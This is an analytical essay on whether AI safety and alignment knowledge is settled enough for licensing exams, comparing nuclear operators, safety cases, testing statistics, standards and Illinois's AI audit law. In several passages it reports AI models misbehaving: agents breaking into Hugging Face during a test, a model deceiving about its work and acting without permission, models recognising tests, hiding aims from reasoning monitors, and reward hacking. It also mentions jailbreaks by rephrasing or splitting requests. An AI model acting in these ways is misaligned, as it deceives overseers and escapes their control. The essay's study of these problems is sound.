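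Safety cases can also turn into what British engineers call "paper safety", documents that only confirm what everyone already believed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

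### Licensed operators who follow procedures

Safety engineers have examinable knowledge and mostly no licence. American reactor operators have both, and still have little professional authority.

Few occupations have written down as much of their work, or test it as often, as operating an American nuclear power reactor. Only supervised trainees and people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may work the controls. The commission catalogues what an operator must know and be able to do, system by system, and rates each item's importance from 1 to 5. Examiners normally use only items rated 2.5 or higher. A candidate for the basic licence must score at least 80 per cent on a 75-question multiple-choice exam and handle staged emergencies in a simulator. The licence is valid only for a named plant and lasts six years, and its holder takes an operating test every year.

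But other people write the procedures she follows, and the commission decides who may join her. In an emergency, a crew may depart from the conditions of the plant's licence if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would be adequate, but a senior operator must approve.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania reduced the discretion of nuclear plant operators. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, while a light on the panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The licensed operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the cooling system. They misread the instruments and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures to start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that a crew could act before it knew the cause. Plants also had to give each shift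 a technical adviser. Training and exams became more demanding in the same years. Operators therefore needed more knowledge, even though they did less of what Abbott calls diagnosis.

This was probably the right decision, since a crew has minutes to act and a wrong diagnosis can destroy the plant. It also fits Jamous and Peloille, who would have expected little authority where rules cover nearly everything, but the employer's power over its staff explains it about as well. Serious events at American reactors became much rarer after the 1980s, but plants changed their equipment, procedures and training at about the same time, so the decline doesn't show whether the exam picks better operators.

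### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

An engineer can program a factory's shut-off to close a valve when a tank is 90 per cent full, and anyone can check whether it does. Developers of a large language model choose its training data and a way of scoring its output instead of writing such rules, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. They can specify some of what they want from the model, but not all of it.

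Without an agreed definition of failure, an engineer drawing a fault tree has trouble naming the event at the top. Everyone can recognise an overflow, but two doctors may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on a drug was harmful, and the answer may depend on an illness the user never mentioned. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the same problem in a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities. Two of the argument's central terms, "stealth" and "basic situational awareness", had no adequate definition.

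Mylius's partial answer is to analyse the system around the model. An analyst doesn't need to know anything about the numbers inside the model to ask what happens if the person who should shut the system down does so an hour late. This seems right, and it makes STPA more useful here than a fault tree. But STPA cannot give the probability that the model will do something that requires a shutdown.

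Independence is a harder problem. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100, and a second model that checks its answers misses one dangerous answer in ten. If the misses are independent of the errors, a dangerous answer gets through on one question in 1,000. But the two models may have been trained on much the same text. If half of the dangerous answers come from a misconception they share, and the checker misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, dangerous answers get through on 5.5 questions in 1,000.

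In a 1986 study, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program separately, then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers find the same things difficult. This problem is likely to be worse with two copies of one AI model, which have much more in common than two students do.

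OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit the harm. This is sound practice, but it helps less if the same weakness can defeat more than one layer. One layer monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intentions out of that reasoning. A model that has learned to hide its aims could therefore defeat both its alignment training and the monitor.

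The third difficulty is that the system keeps changing. The factory can look up how often its kind of valve sticks because thousands of nearly identical valves have been in use for years. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within a couple of months, but dropped the release in September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the new model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A year of good behaviour by the older model would have been a poor predictor of how the new one behaved.

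### What ten thousand clean tests can prove

An engineer who cannot calculate a failure rate from the parts can try to measure it by testing the whole system. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of occasions. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

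(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound.

If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. Even within that bound, a model that answers ten million questions a day could fail on 3,000 of them. Showing that it fails less than once in a million answers would take three million trials without a failure.

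Aviation has the same problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. Engineers rely instead on what they know of the design. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests.

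For a language model, even the bound of 3/*n* is usually too optimistic. The calculation assumes that each trial is drawn independently and at random from the situations in which people will use the system. Testers often write a hundred basic prompts and make a hundred variants of each. If the model treats all the variants of a prompt alike, those 10,000 tests contain about as much information as 100, and the bound rises from 0.03 per cent to about 3 per cent. Testers' prompts also differ from real use because some users will deliberately search for whatever the testers missed. The calculation also assumes that every failure is detected. If the grader, often another model, misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles.

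A valve also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may not. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in 2026, warned that the latest models may notice that they are being tested, try to score well, and behave quite differently in real use (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). If a model does this, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in real use.

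Better-designed tests have some of the same problems. The Google DeepMind argument relied on simplified tasks as stand-ins for real deployment. Researchers who weighed the results found only weak support for the argument's stronger claims, that the model was less stealthy than the best humans and that it had too little awareness of its situation to matter in deployment.

### Standards that put the AI behind a switch

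Standards bodies have been cautious about AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop components in the first class under existing standards. Components in the second class need additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements for companies to meet, but the committee began work on a follow-up, TS 22440, that would contain some.

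TR 5469 also discusses designs in which a conventional device limits what the AI can do. In the paint factory, a learned model could decide how fast to fill the tank while an ordinary float switch shuts the valve at 90 per cent. The engineer would then need to know the switch's failure rate but almost nothing about the model. This is the best way to apply the old methods to AI, and a safety engineer could be examined on it today. It works because an overflow depends on one quantity that a cheap device can measure. No such device can detect a bad medical answer or a hidden flaw in a program that a model has written.

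Other standards avoid the problem by covering the company instead of the model. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as how it assigns responsibility and keeps records, so a company could meet it in full and still train a model that deceives users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names it among the standards behind the company's approach to risk.

### OpenAI's "aspirational north star"

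In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. That September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company now writes safety cases before any reinforcement-learning run that it expects to increase capability significantly, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reported. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) On 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

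The guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

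The written dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry about people who look only for good news, though its author also works for the company. In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the assessors have less access than Altman had promised.

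In March, Feakins and colleagues criticised earlier safety cases for AI. In most of these cases, the argument was that a finished model was safe to release because tests had found nothing wrong, whereas a conventional safety case covers a system from its first design until it goes out of service. In one case, they found evidence cited for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is irrelevant if the researchers leave out the methods that produced it.

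OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this, since they apply before training starts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that they did not cover deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

The missing argument is a bigger gap. The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices, and following all of them does not establish how much risk remains. The owner of the paint factory could truthfully list a shut-off, an alarm and regular drills without mentioning the shared sensor. thezvi thought OpenAI's list was a good one to aspire to and far ahead of current practice, but worried about its reliance on enumerating risks and doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.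 He also wanted a model's attempt at something forbidden to count as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses on the same reasoning, since they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from people who have worked in nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that OpenAI and its rivals work with "far less redundancy and rigor". Those people could help a good deal with alarms, vetoes, staffing and accident investigation, where the machine's inner workings matter less, but they could not supply a table of failure rates for AI systems.

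### Standards before accidents

In a Columbia law review article, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) argue that AI standards are arriving in an unusual order, before engineers have stable norms or much experience of accidents. Railway companies had accidents first, then agreed on better brakes and couplings, and the law adopted the results. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to treat AI standards as evidence of what a careful company might do, not as a definition of its duty.

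The article discloses that ChatGPT helped with the research and drafting. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the parts on past cases and on AI liability from the author's outlines and a survey of 107 cases, and in one prompt the author asked it to find a false citation in its own work. Those parts deserve some extra checking. The argument about timing appears mainly in an earlier part of the article. A footnote there describes a related claim, that standards usually become legally relevant later in a technology's life, as an intuition that future work could test.

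Nuclear power is a difficult case for the view that a field must codify its knowledge before its practitioners can be licensed. Congress required licences for reactor operators in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its catalogues of what operators must know about three decades later, after the Three Mile Island accident. But reactor physicists in 1954 could already calculate a good deal about how a new reactor would behave, and AI developers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do.

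AI companies have also started to have accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems to cut them off from the internet and concluded that training frontier models without live internet access was the responsible approach. Railways also adopted their brakes in response to accidents, but so far OpenAI's rule is one company's conclusion from a few months of incidents. An examiner who marked a candidate wrong for disagreeing with it would have little else to cite.

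## AI alignment and whether it has settled knowledge to examine

No older industry has a theory that predicts what a trained model will do. If anyone develops one, it will probably be researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. An exam for people who make AI safe would therefore have to draw on alignment research. Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it lacks an agreed framework of theories and methods. That doesn't rule out an exam, since American medical boards had plenty to ask about anatomy while doctors disagreed about remedies.

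### A field still defining its terms

Dovetail, which works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals, says in *Pre-paradigmatic* that alignment researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Many of its own research problems consist of finding definitions. The word "goal", for example, may mean what the developer wanted, the formula that training optimises, or what the finished system actually pursues, depending on the researcher. An exam candidate asked whether a model "has the wrong goal" could therefore give three different answers and defend each one.

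Surveys of the field define alignment differently. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, describes the aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. By that definition, a finished system could be aligned or not. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

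LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. One of his examples is software that predicts crime from past arrests. The arrest records carry past bias into the predictions, and the neighbourhoods that suffer most have the least power to correct it. A police force and a resident might disagree about whether the system is aligned. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem that institutions have to keep managing and that engineers cannot solve by design alone. If he is right, an exam in machine learning would cover only part of the subject.

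Even the field's name has been unstable. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes a colleague who said that he just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier he might have said the opposite.

People are also still proposing rules for what counts as evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends, among other things, that researchers register experimental designs in advance and make no claim stronger than their evidence. It builds on a series of essays by Nora Ammann, who asked how the field should measure progress but deliberately set no formal rules. These proposals are weaker evidence of immaturity than they may seem, since doctors were still arguing about registering their trials a century after medicine became a licensed profession.

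### Agreement on the problems

Dovetail concedes in its definition that researchers agree on a cluster of problems, and this agreement matters for an exam. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases (negative side effects). It might cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every room (scalable oversight). While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

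Researchers have also begun to share a vocabulary. Ji and colleagues divide the field into "forward alignment" (training a system to behave well) and "backward alignment" (checking and governing the result). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adopts both terms to decide which techniques to compare.

Kuhn held that a paradigm requires a shared standard for a good solution as well as shared problems. Shared problems alone may still be enough for part of an exam, because an engineer who recognises reward hacking can stop a product from going on sale even if she doesn't know how to remove the fault through training.

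### Reasons not to hurry

Some researchers accept that alignment has no paradigm and think choosing one soon would be a mistake. A field can adopt a paradigm by settling on a fundamental concept, such as agency, and working out its theory, but that could take decades. It can also fix one definition of the problem, but then it excludes every danger outside that definition.

The history of AI alignment supports those who doubt that the field has settled knowledge to examine. *What just happened?*, a critical account by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes two competing views from the 2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on alignment, wanted to understand intelligence mathematically. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that people might build very capable AI with roughly the methods they already had, and that researchers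 should study how to align such systems. According to the post, events have since borne out his expectation about how AI would develop. If MIRI's supporters had written an alignment exam in 2015, it might have required knowledge of decision theory and included no questions on neural networks.

This is a good argument against a compulsory exam that enforces one school's answers, but a weaker one against having any exam, because an exam could test what the schools have in common. It also suggests that a committee could not create a paradigm by publishing a body of knowledge, because on Kuhn's account a school wins by solving problems that its rivals also consider important.

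### Alignment as ordinary machine learning

A blunter reply is that the debate about paradigms is out of date, because alignment has become a branch of machine learning and will progress in the same way. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* supports this prediction by arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind today's large models, has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and very little from theory. The author expects alignment to be solved through experiments too, and is sceptical of attempts to do it through mathematical proof.

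If alignment is part of machine learning, it has that field's textbooks, standard methods and worked exercises, and an examiner could use them. But machine learning researchers also judge a solution by its result on a test that everyone accepts, and alignment researchers have more trouble agreeing on such a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A model may therefore score better only because it has learned to recognize a test.

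*What just happened?* accepts that alignment turned into empirical engineering, and regards this as a failure. Its main example is training on human preferences. Christiano and others worked on this partly as a step towards overseeing more capable systems, but it also made language models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. The post argues that the distinction between alignment research and research that simply makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. Passing an exam on preference training would show that someone could help build a product, but the exam would need a separate question to test whether she could tell when the product was dangerous.

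Alignment researchers gained influence well before they had settled knowledge. According to the post, people who justified their work as safety research held senior positions at OpenAI and its rivals and helped decide which models to build. But they had this influence as employees and founders, which falls short of professional authority. Nobody needs an alignment researcher's signature the way a builder needs a civil engineer's seal, and an employer can replace a researcher who objects.

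### What could go on an exam today

There is no agreed way to measure a paradigm, so it is hard to test whether AI alignment has one. An easier question for an examiner is whether competent people from different schools of thought would mark the same answer as right.

| Degree of agreement | Topics | What an examiner could fairly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | How preference training works; reward hacking; failures outside training conditions; the limits of present safeguards | How the method works, and what probably went wrong in a described case |
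| Agreed as a problem, with no agreed solution | Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers; explaining a model's inner workings; testing a model that can recognise a test | Why the problem is hard, and what each proposal assumes |
| Disputed | Whether present methods will hold for much stronger systems; whether to build in values from the start of training | The main arguments on each side, but not who is right |

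**Agreed.** To train a model on preferences, a developer has it write two answers to the same question and pays people to choose the better one. After collecting many choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. If 75 people in 100 prefer A, then d should be about 1.1, because e^1.1 is about 3 and the odds are three to one. The developer then adjusts the original model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

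OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with this method to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. An examiner can also ask about the method's faults. For example, if half of all users want blunt medical advice and half want gentle advice, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if no user had a preference. Ji and colleagues argue more generally that a single reward model may not adequately represent a society whose members want different things.

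Reward hacking follows from the same procedure. The score is a stand-in for what people want, so a system can raise the score without doing the job. If the people choosing between answers tend to pick the more confident one, a model can earn a higher score by sounding confident when it is wrong. Ji and colleagues cite research in which more capable systems exploited a faulty score more, so developers cannot assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

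A system can also fail when it was trained on the right score. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Ji and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but had learned the wrong goal.

An examiner would have to be careful with the terms "goal misgeneralisation" and "reward hacking". Ji and colleagues discuss a chatbot that its developers trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, but that still gives someone detailed harmful instructions. This looks like goal misgeneralisation if the people who compared its answers during training would have marked such an answer down, but it is reward hacking if they had in practice been rewarding helpfulness above everything else. Two good candidates could label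 the failure differently, so a fair question would describe the training or give marks for the reasoning.

There is also wide agreement about the limits of present safeguards. Bengio and colleagues drew on over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They report that tricking a model into producing harmful material has become harder, but users still sometimes manage it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The experts did not all endorse every sentence, and the report makes no policy recommendations, but it is probably the closest thing alignment has to a statement that rival camps have read and corrected.

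Preference training assumes that people can tell which of two answers is better. That assumption fails if a model writes two versions of a 100,000-line program and the reviewer has only an afternoon to compare them. She may choose the version with clearer comments and miss a flaw that would let an attacker in. Researchers agree that this is a problem, and they call the search for a remedy scalable oversight.

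In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about a program that a reviewer is checking, and one points to the line it claims is faulty. The reviewer then has to judge one line instead of 100,000. This helps only if judging the argument is easier than judging the program and an honest debater tends to beat a dishonest one.

Another proposal, iterated amplification, splits the work among many AI assistants, each with a piece small enough to check. *What just happened?* agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that this hides the hard part in how the pieces interact. For example, every function in the program might be harmless by itself, while two of them together leak a password. A third proposal, recursive reward modelling, trains AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. The post describes the three proposals as probably equivalent, but its author isn't sure, so an exam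 marker would probably struggle to grade an answer on whether they are.

Researchers can run a small version of the problem by letting a weak model supervise a strong one. They measure how much of the gap between the two the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (result with weak supervision − weak model's own result) / (result with correct supervision − weak model's own result)

If the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and the strong model reaches 80 per cent when trained on correct answers, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the strong model reaches 74 per cent when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 14 of those points, or 70 per cent of the gap. An examiner could already set this calculation, but somebody has to know the correct answers to work out the 80 per cent figure. Scalable oversight is meant for situations where a system is more capable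 than every available person at a task, and there nobody may be able to work out that figure.

American medical boards left treatment out of their exams because it was disputed. An alignment exam could leave out oversight for the same reason. It would then resemble the software engineers' guide, which included generally accepted knowledge but omitted the specialised methods that dangerous systems need.

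Researchers disagree most about whether today's methods will work on systems much more capable than today's. *How hard a problem is alignment?* addresses this question with a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme and the unsolved mathematics problem P versus NP in between.

The post estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety, with a midpoint of about 10,000. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000, and reaching the Moon took more than three million. On the midpoint figure, between a third and two-thirds of the work is done if alignment takes as much work as steam engine safety, and about 0.3 per cent if it takes as much as Apollo. The author guesses that 10 to 20 per cent is done. Language models produced most of these estimates,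 and two of them disagreed considerably about the same data, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how widely opinions vary.

The comparison with P versus NP matters most for an exam, because more effort of the same kind might not help at all. People who favour it think alignment needs a discovery that few or no researchers are looking for. They often expect current methods to stop working once a system is clever enough to get round them. In that case, most of what a candidate could learn today would be irrelevant to the systems that worry people most. The author finds this less likely. In most fields, engineers reach acceptable safety by adding precautions and fixing holes, and the author expects AI to be more like air safety than cryptography, but also grants that nobody could have made aircraft safe without understanding how air flows over a wing.

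Developers currently train a model to be capable and then align it with human values. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves the model easily misaligned and that developers should build values in from the beginning. If this is right, a candidate could explain preference training perfectly and still be describing a method that a good developer would no longer rely on.

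These disputes are hard to resolve by experiment, because nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist yet. Optimists treat good results on present models as evidence about later ones, while pessimists think the dangerous differences will appear only in systems strong enough to exploit them. Each new generation of models gives both sides more evidence, but pessimists can always say, perhaps correctly, that the important threshold is still ahead.

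### What surveys of researchers can tell an examiner

Surveys confirm that opinion is divided, though most of them cover the wrong people or the wrong question. In one reported by Ji and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. In another, 36 per cent of researchers in language technology thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of nuclear war. Most of these respondents did not work on alignment, and Ji and colleagues warn that such answers may depend on the exact wording of the questions.

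In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Individual estimates covered most of the range from 0 to 100 per cent. The survey was small and took place before ChatGPT was released.

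Two researchers can disagree about the chance of catastrophe and still give the same advice about a particular model, just as two doctors can disagree about a patient's prospects and prescribe the same drug. An examiner would therefore learn more from surveying researchers from rival schools about what they would do in twenty specific situations than from asking them to estimate that chance. One situation might involve a model that behaves worse when nothing indicates that it is being watched. The exam could include the questions on which the researchers agreed.

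### How long the answers last

An exam also needs answers that stay right until somebody revises it. Course contents offer a rough check of whether alignment has such answers. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew up a syllabus for a widely used course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, with seven weeks of teaching. By 2024 the training organisation BlueDot Impact ran the course, which again had seven taught units. Six of them had a recognisable predecessor in the 2021 syllabus: the prospects for advanced AI, the nature of alignment, learning from human feedback, scalable oversight, governance, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

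Interpretability had grown from half a week to a whole unit. MIRI's mathematical programme, which had filled the other half of that week, no longer had a place among the units. A new unit covered robustness, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and control (limiting the damage that a misaligned model could do).

The 2016 agenda has held up somewhat less well. Three of its five problems are still major topics in the February 2024 version of the survey by Ji and colleagues: reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift. Negative side effects and safe exploration have no sections of their own. At that rate, half of the topics would disappear in about ten years. But with only five topics, the estimate would be about 24 years if one more had remained, and six years if one fewer had.

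Headings also change more slowly than the rest of a syllabus. "Scalable oversight" was a topic in 2016 and still is, but the methods students read about under that heading, which are what an exam tests, have changed a good deal.

If knowledge goes out of date at a steady rate, with half of it gone after h years, then the share that is still valid after T years is

share still valid = 2^(−T/h)

The table shows this for an exam that examiners revise every six years, roughly the cycle for American engineering exams. The half-lives of two and ten years are illustrations, but the figure of 45 years comes from research on liver disease. In 2002 Thierry Poynard and colleagues published a review of 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from between 1945 and 1999. They judged 60 per cent still true, 19 per cent obsolete and 21 per cent false.

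| Half-life of the knowledge | Still valid after six years | Valid questions left out of 80 | Average share valid over the six years | Time until a tenth is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 10 | 42% | Under 4 months |
| 10 years | 66% | 53 | 82% | 18 months |
| 45 years | 91% | 73 | 96% | Nearly 7 years |

If the field's knowledge had a half-life of two years, examiners would have to revise an exam three or four times a year to keep at least nine in ten of its answers correct. Licence holders would also need frequent retesting, because their knowledge would go out of date as fast as the exam.

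A single half-life is unlikely to fit all of alignment. The formula for turning preferences into scores is mathematics and will stay correct, though people may stop using it. A statement about which attacks current safeguards can resist may be wrong within months. If half the questions in an 80-question exam had a half-life of 45 years and the other half had one of two years, about 41 questions would still be correct after six years, about 36 of them from the durable half. Examiners could keep the exam valid by setting only durable questions, but a candidate could then pass without knowing anything about the models her employer was about to release.

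### Questions that 2026 would have changed

Events this year show how quickly the less durable answers can change. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote, using evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This does not refute the February statement, but an examiner would have wanted to recheck any question based on it.

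OpenAI also stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. In 2025, an exam candidate might have earned full marks for recommending that developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A year later, a candidate would also have to explain how developers could tell whether that reasoning still revealed enough to be worth reading.

The other development is the effort to automate alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published research on automated researchers, and Anthropic attached a caveat about comparing them with humans. Such comparisons can mislead when the AI system gets more attempts than the person. If a system has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each of 100 independent attempts,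 it will almost certainly solve it at least once. A person who gets one attempt and has a 30 per cent chance will look worse, although she is six times as likely to succeed on any given try. The 100 attempts are also useful only if somebody can recognise a successful one.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* lists what would be left for people if AI systems did most of the research, including having the ideas, planning, supervising, and checking the results several times over. This is mostly what Jamous and Peloille called indeterminacy, and it is the hardest part to examine. A written exam on the codified part, meanwhile, might not exclude anyone. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine but still struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. If the systems that alignment researchers are supposed to check could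 pass the researchers' own exam, a pass would be weak evidence of a person's ability to check them.

### Examining people with a planted fault

Nobody has shown that people who score higher on an exam about alignment build safer systems. To test this, researchers would need results from an established licensing exam and an agreed measure of how aligned a finished system is, and the field has neither.

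A practical test could avoid part of this difficulty if the examiner created the fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in how reward models score answers. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth did not, but it could only exchange messages with the model and could not inspect its internals or training data.

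A test in which candidates look for something the examiner has planted is closer to a surgeon's practical exam than to a multiple-choice paper. Because the examiner knows what she planted, markers would agree on the result without having to agree on a theory of alignment or on the best way to look. Candidates from rival schools could use their own methods, and the results of many such tests might show whose methods worked.

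Four teams and one model are too few to show that, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. An examiner would have to keep inventing new faults, since candidates would soon learn to look for the old ones. She could check whether the test measured a useful skill by counting how many real faults the candidates later found at work before release, but she would not know how many they had missed.

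## AI auditors and the laws that call for them

Legislators have passed laws on AI auditors before anyone has proved that an exam can identify people who are good at checking AI models. In 2026 Illinois ordered the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors, California passed two laws on who may be an AI auditor, and six technology companies promised the White House that they would bring in auditors or evaluators. None of these measures requires auditors to pass an exam.

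An AI auditor can read a company's records to find out whether it tested a model before release, as it had promised, or she can test the model herself. A competent accountant could fairly quickly learn to check the records, but testing the model depends on methods that researchers are still working out.

### Illinois orders an annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model giving someone expert help with a biological weapon. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

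The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones. The act does not describe that expertise, so a firm can qualify partly by having hired experts whose knowledge nobody has defined. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the accountants' term for their rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to plan an audit and weigh evidence, but not how to test whether a chatbot will help a terrorist.

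The act is more exact about independence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs a report that describes the method, assesses the company's internal controls and names everyone who worked on it. The company must give the auditors access to its materials, though it may restrict note-taking and make them read on its premises. It then publishes the report with redactions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

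Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any that scores above 20 per cent. The auditor checks the date and results of the latest test and sees that the model scored 12 per cent, so the company has kept its promise. But the company chose both the test and the limit, and a determined user might have got far more out of the model than the company's testers did. A diligent auditor could investigate this, since the framework has to cover how the company reviews its safeguards, but the act does not clearly require her to run the model.

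James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist testing labs have that experience, but many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis think the statute forbids such relationships. That goes a little far, because the statute bans financial interests, and a research relationship need not involve one. They also have a business reason to want a new assurance profession, but they are right that Illinois set up no licence, register or disciplinary board for the auditors.

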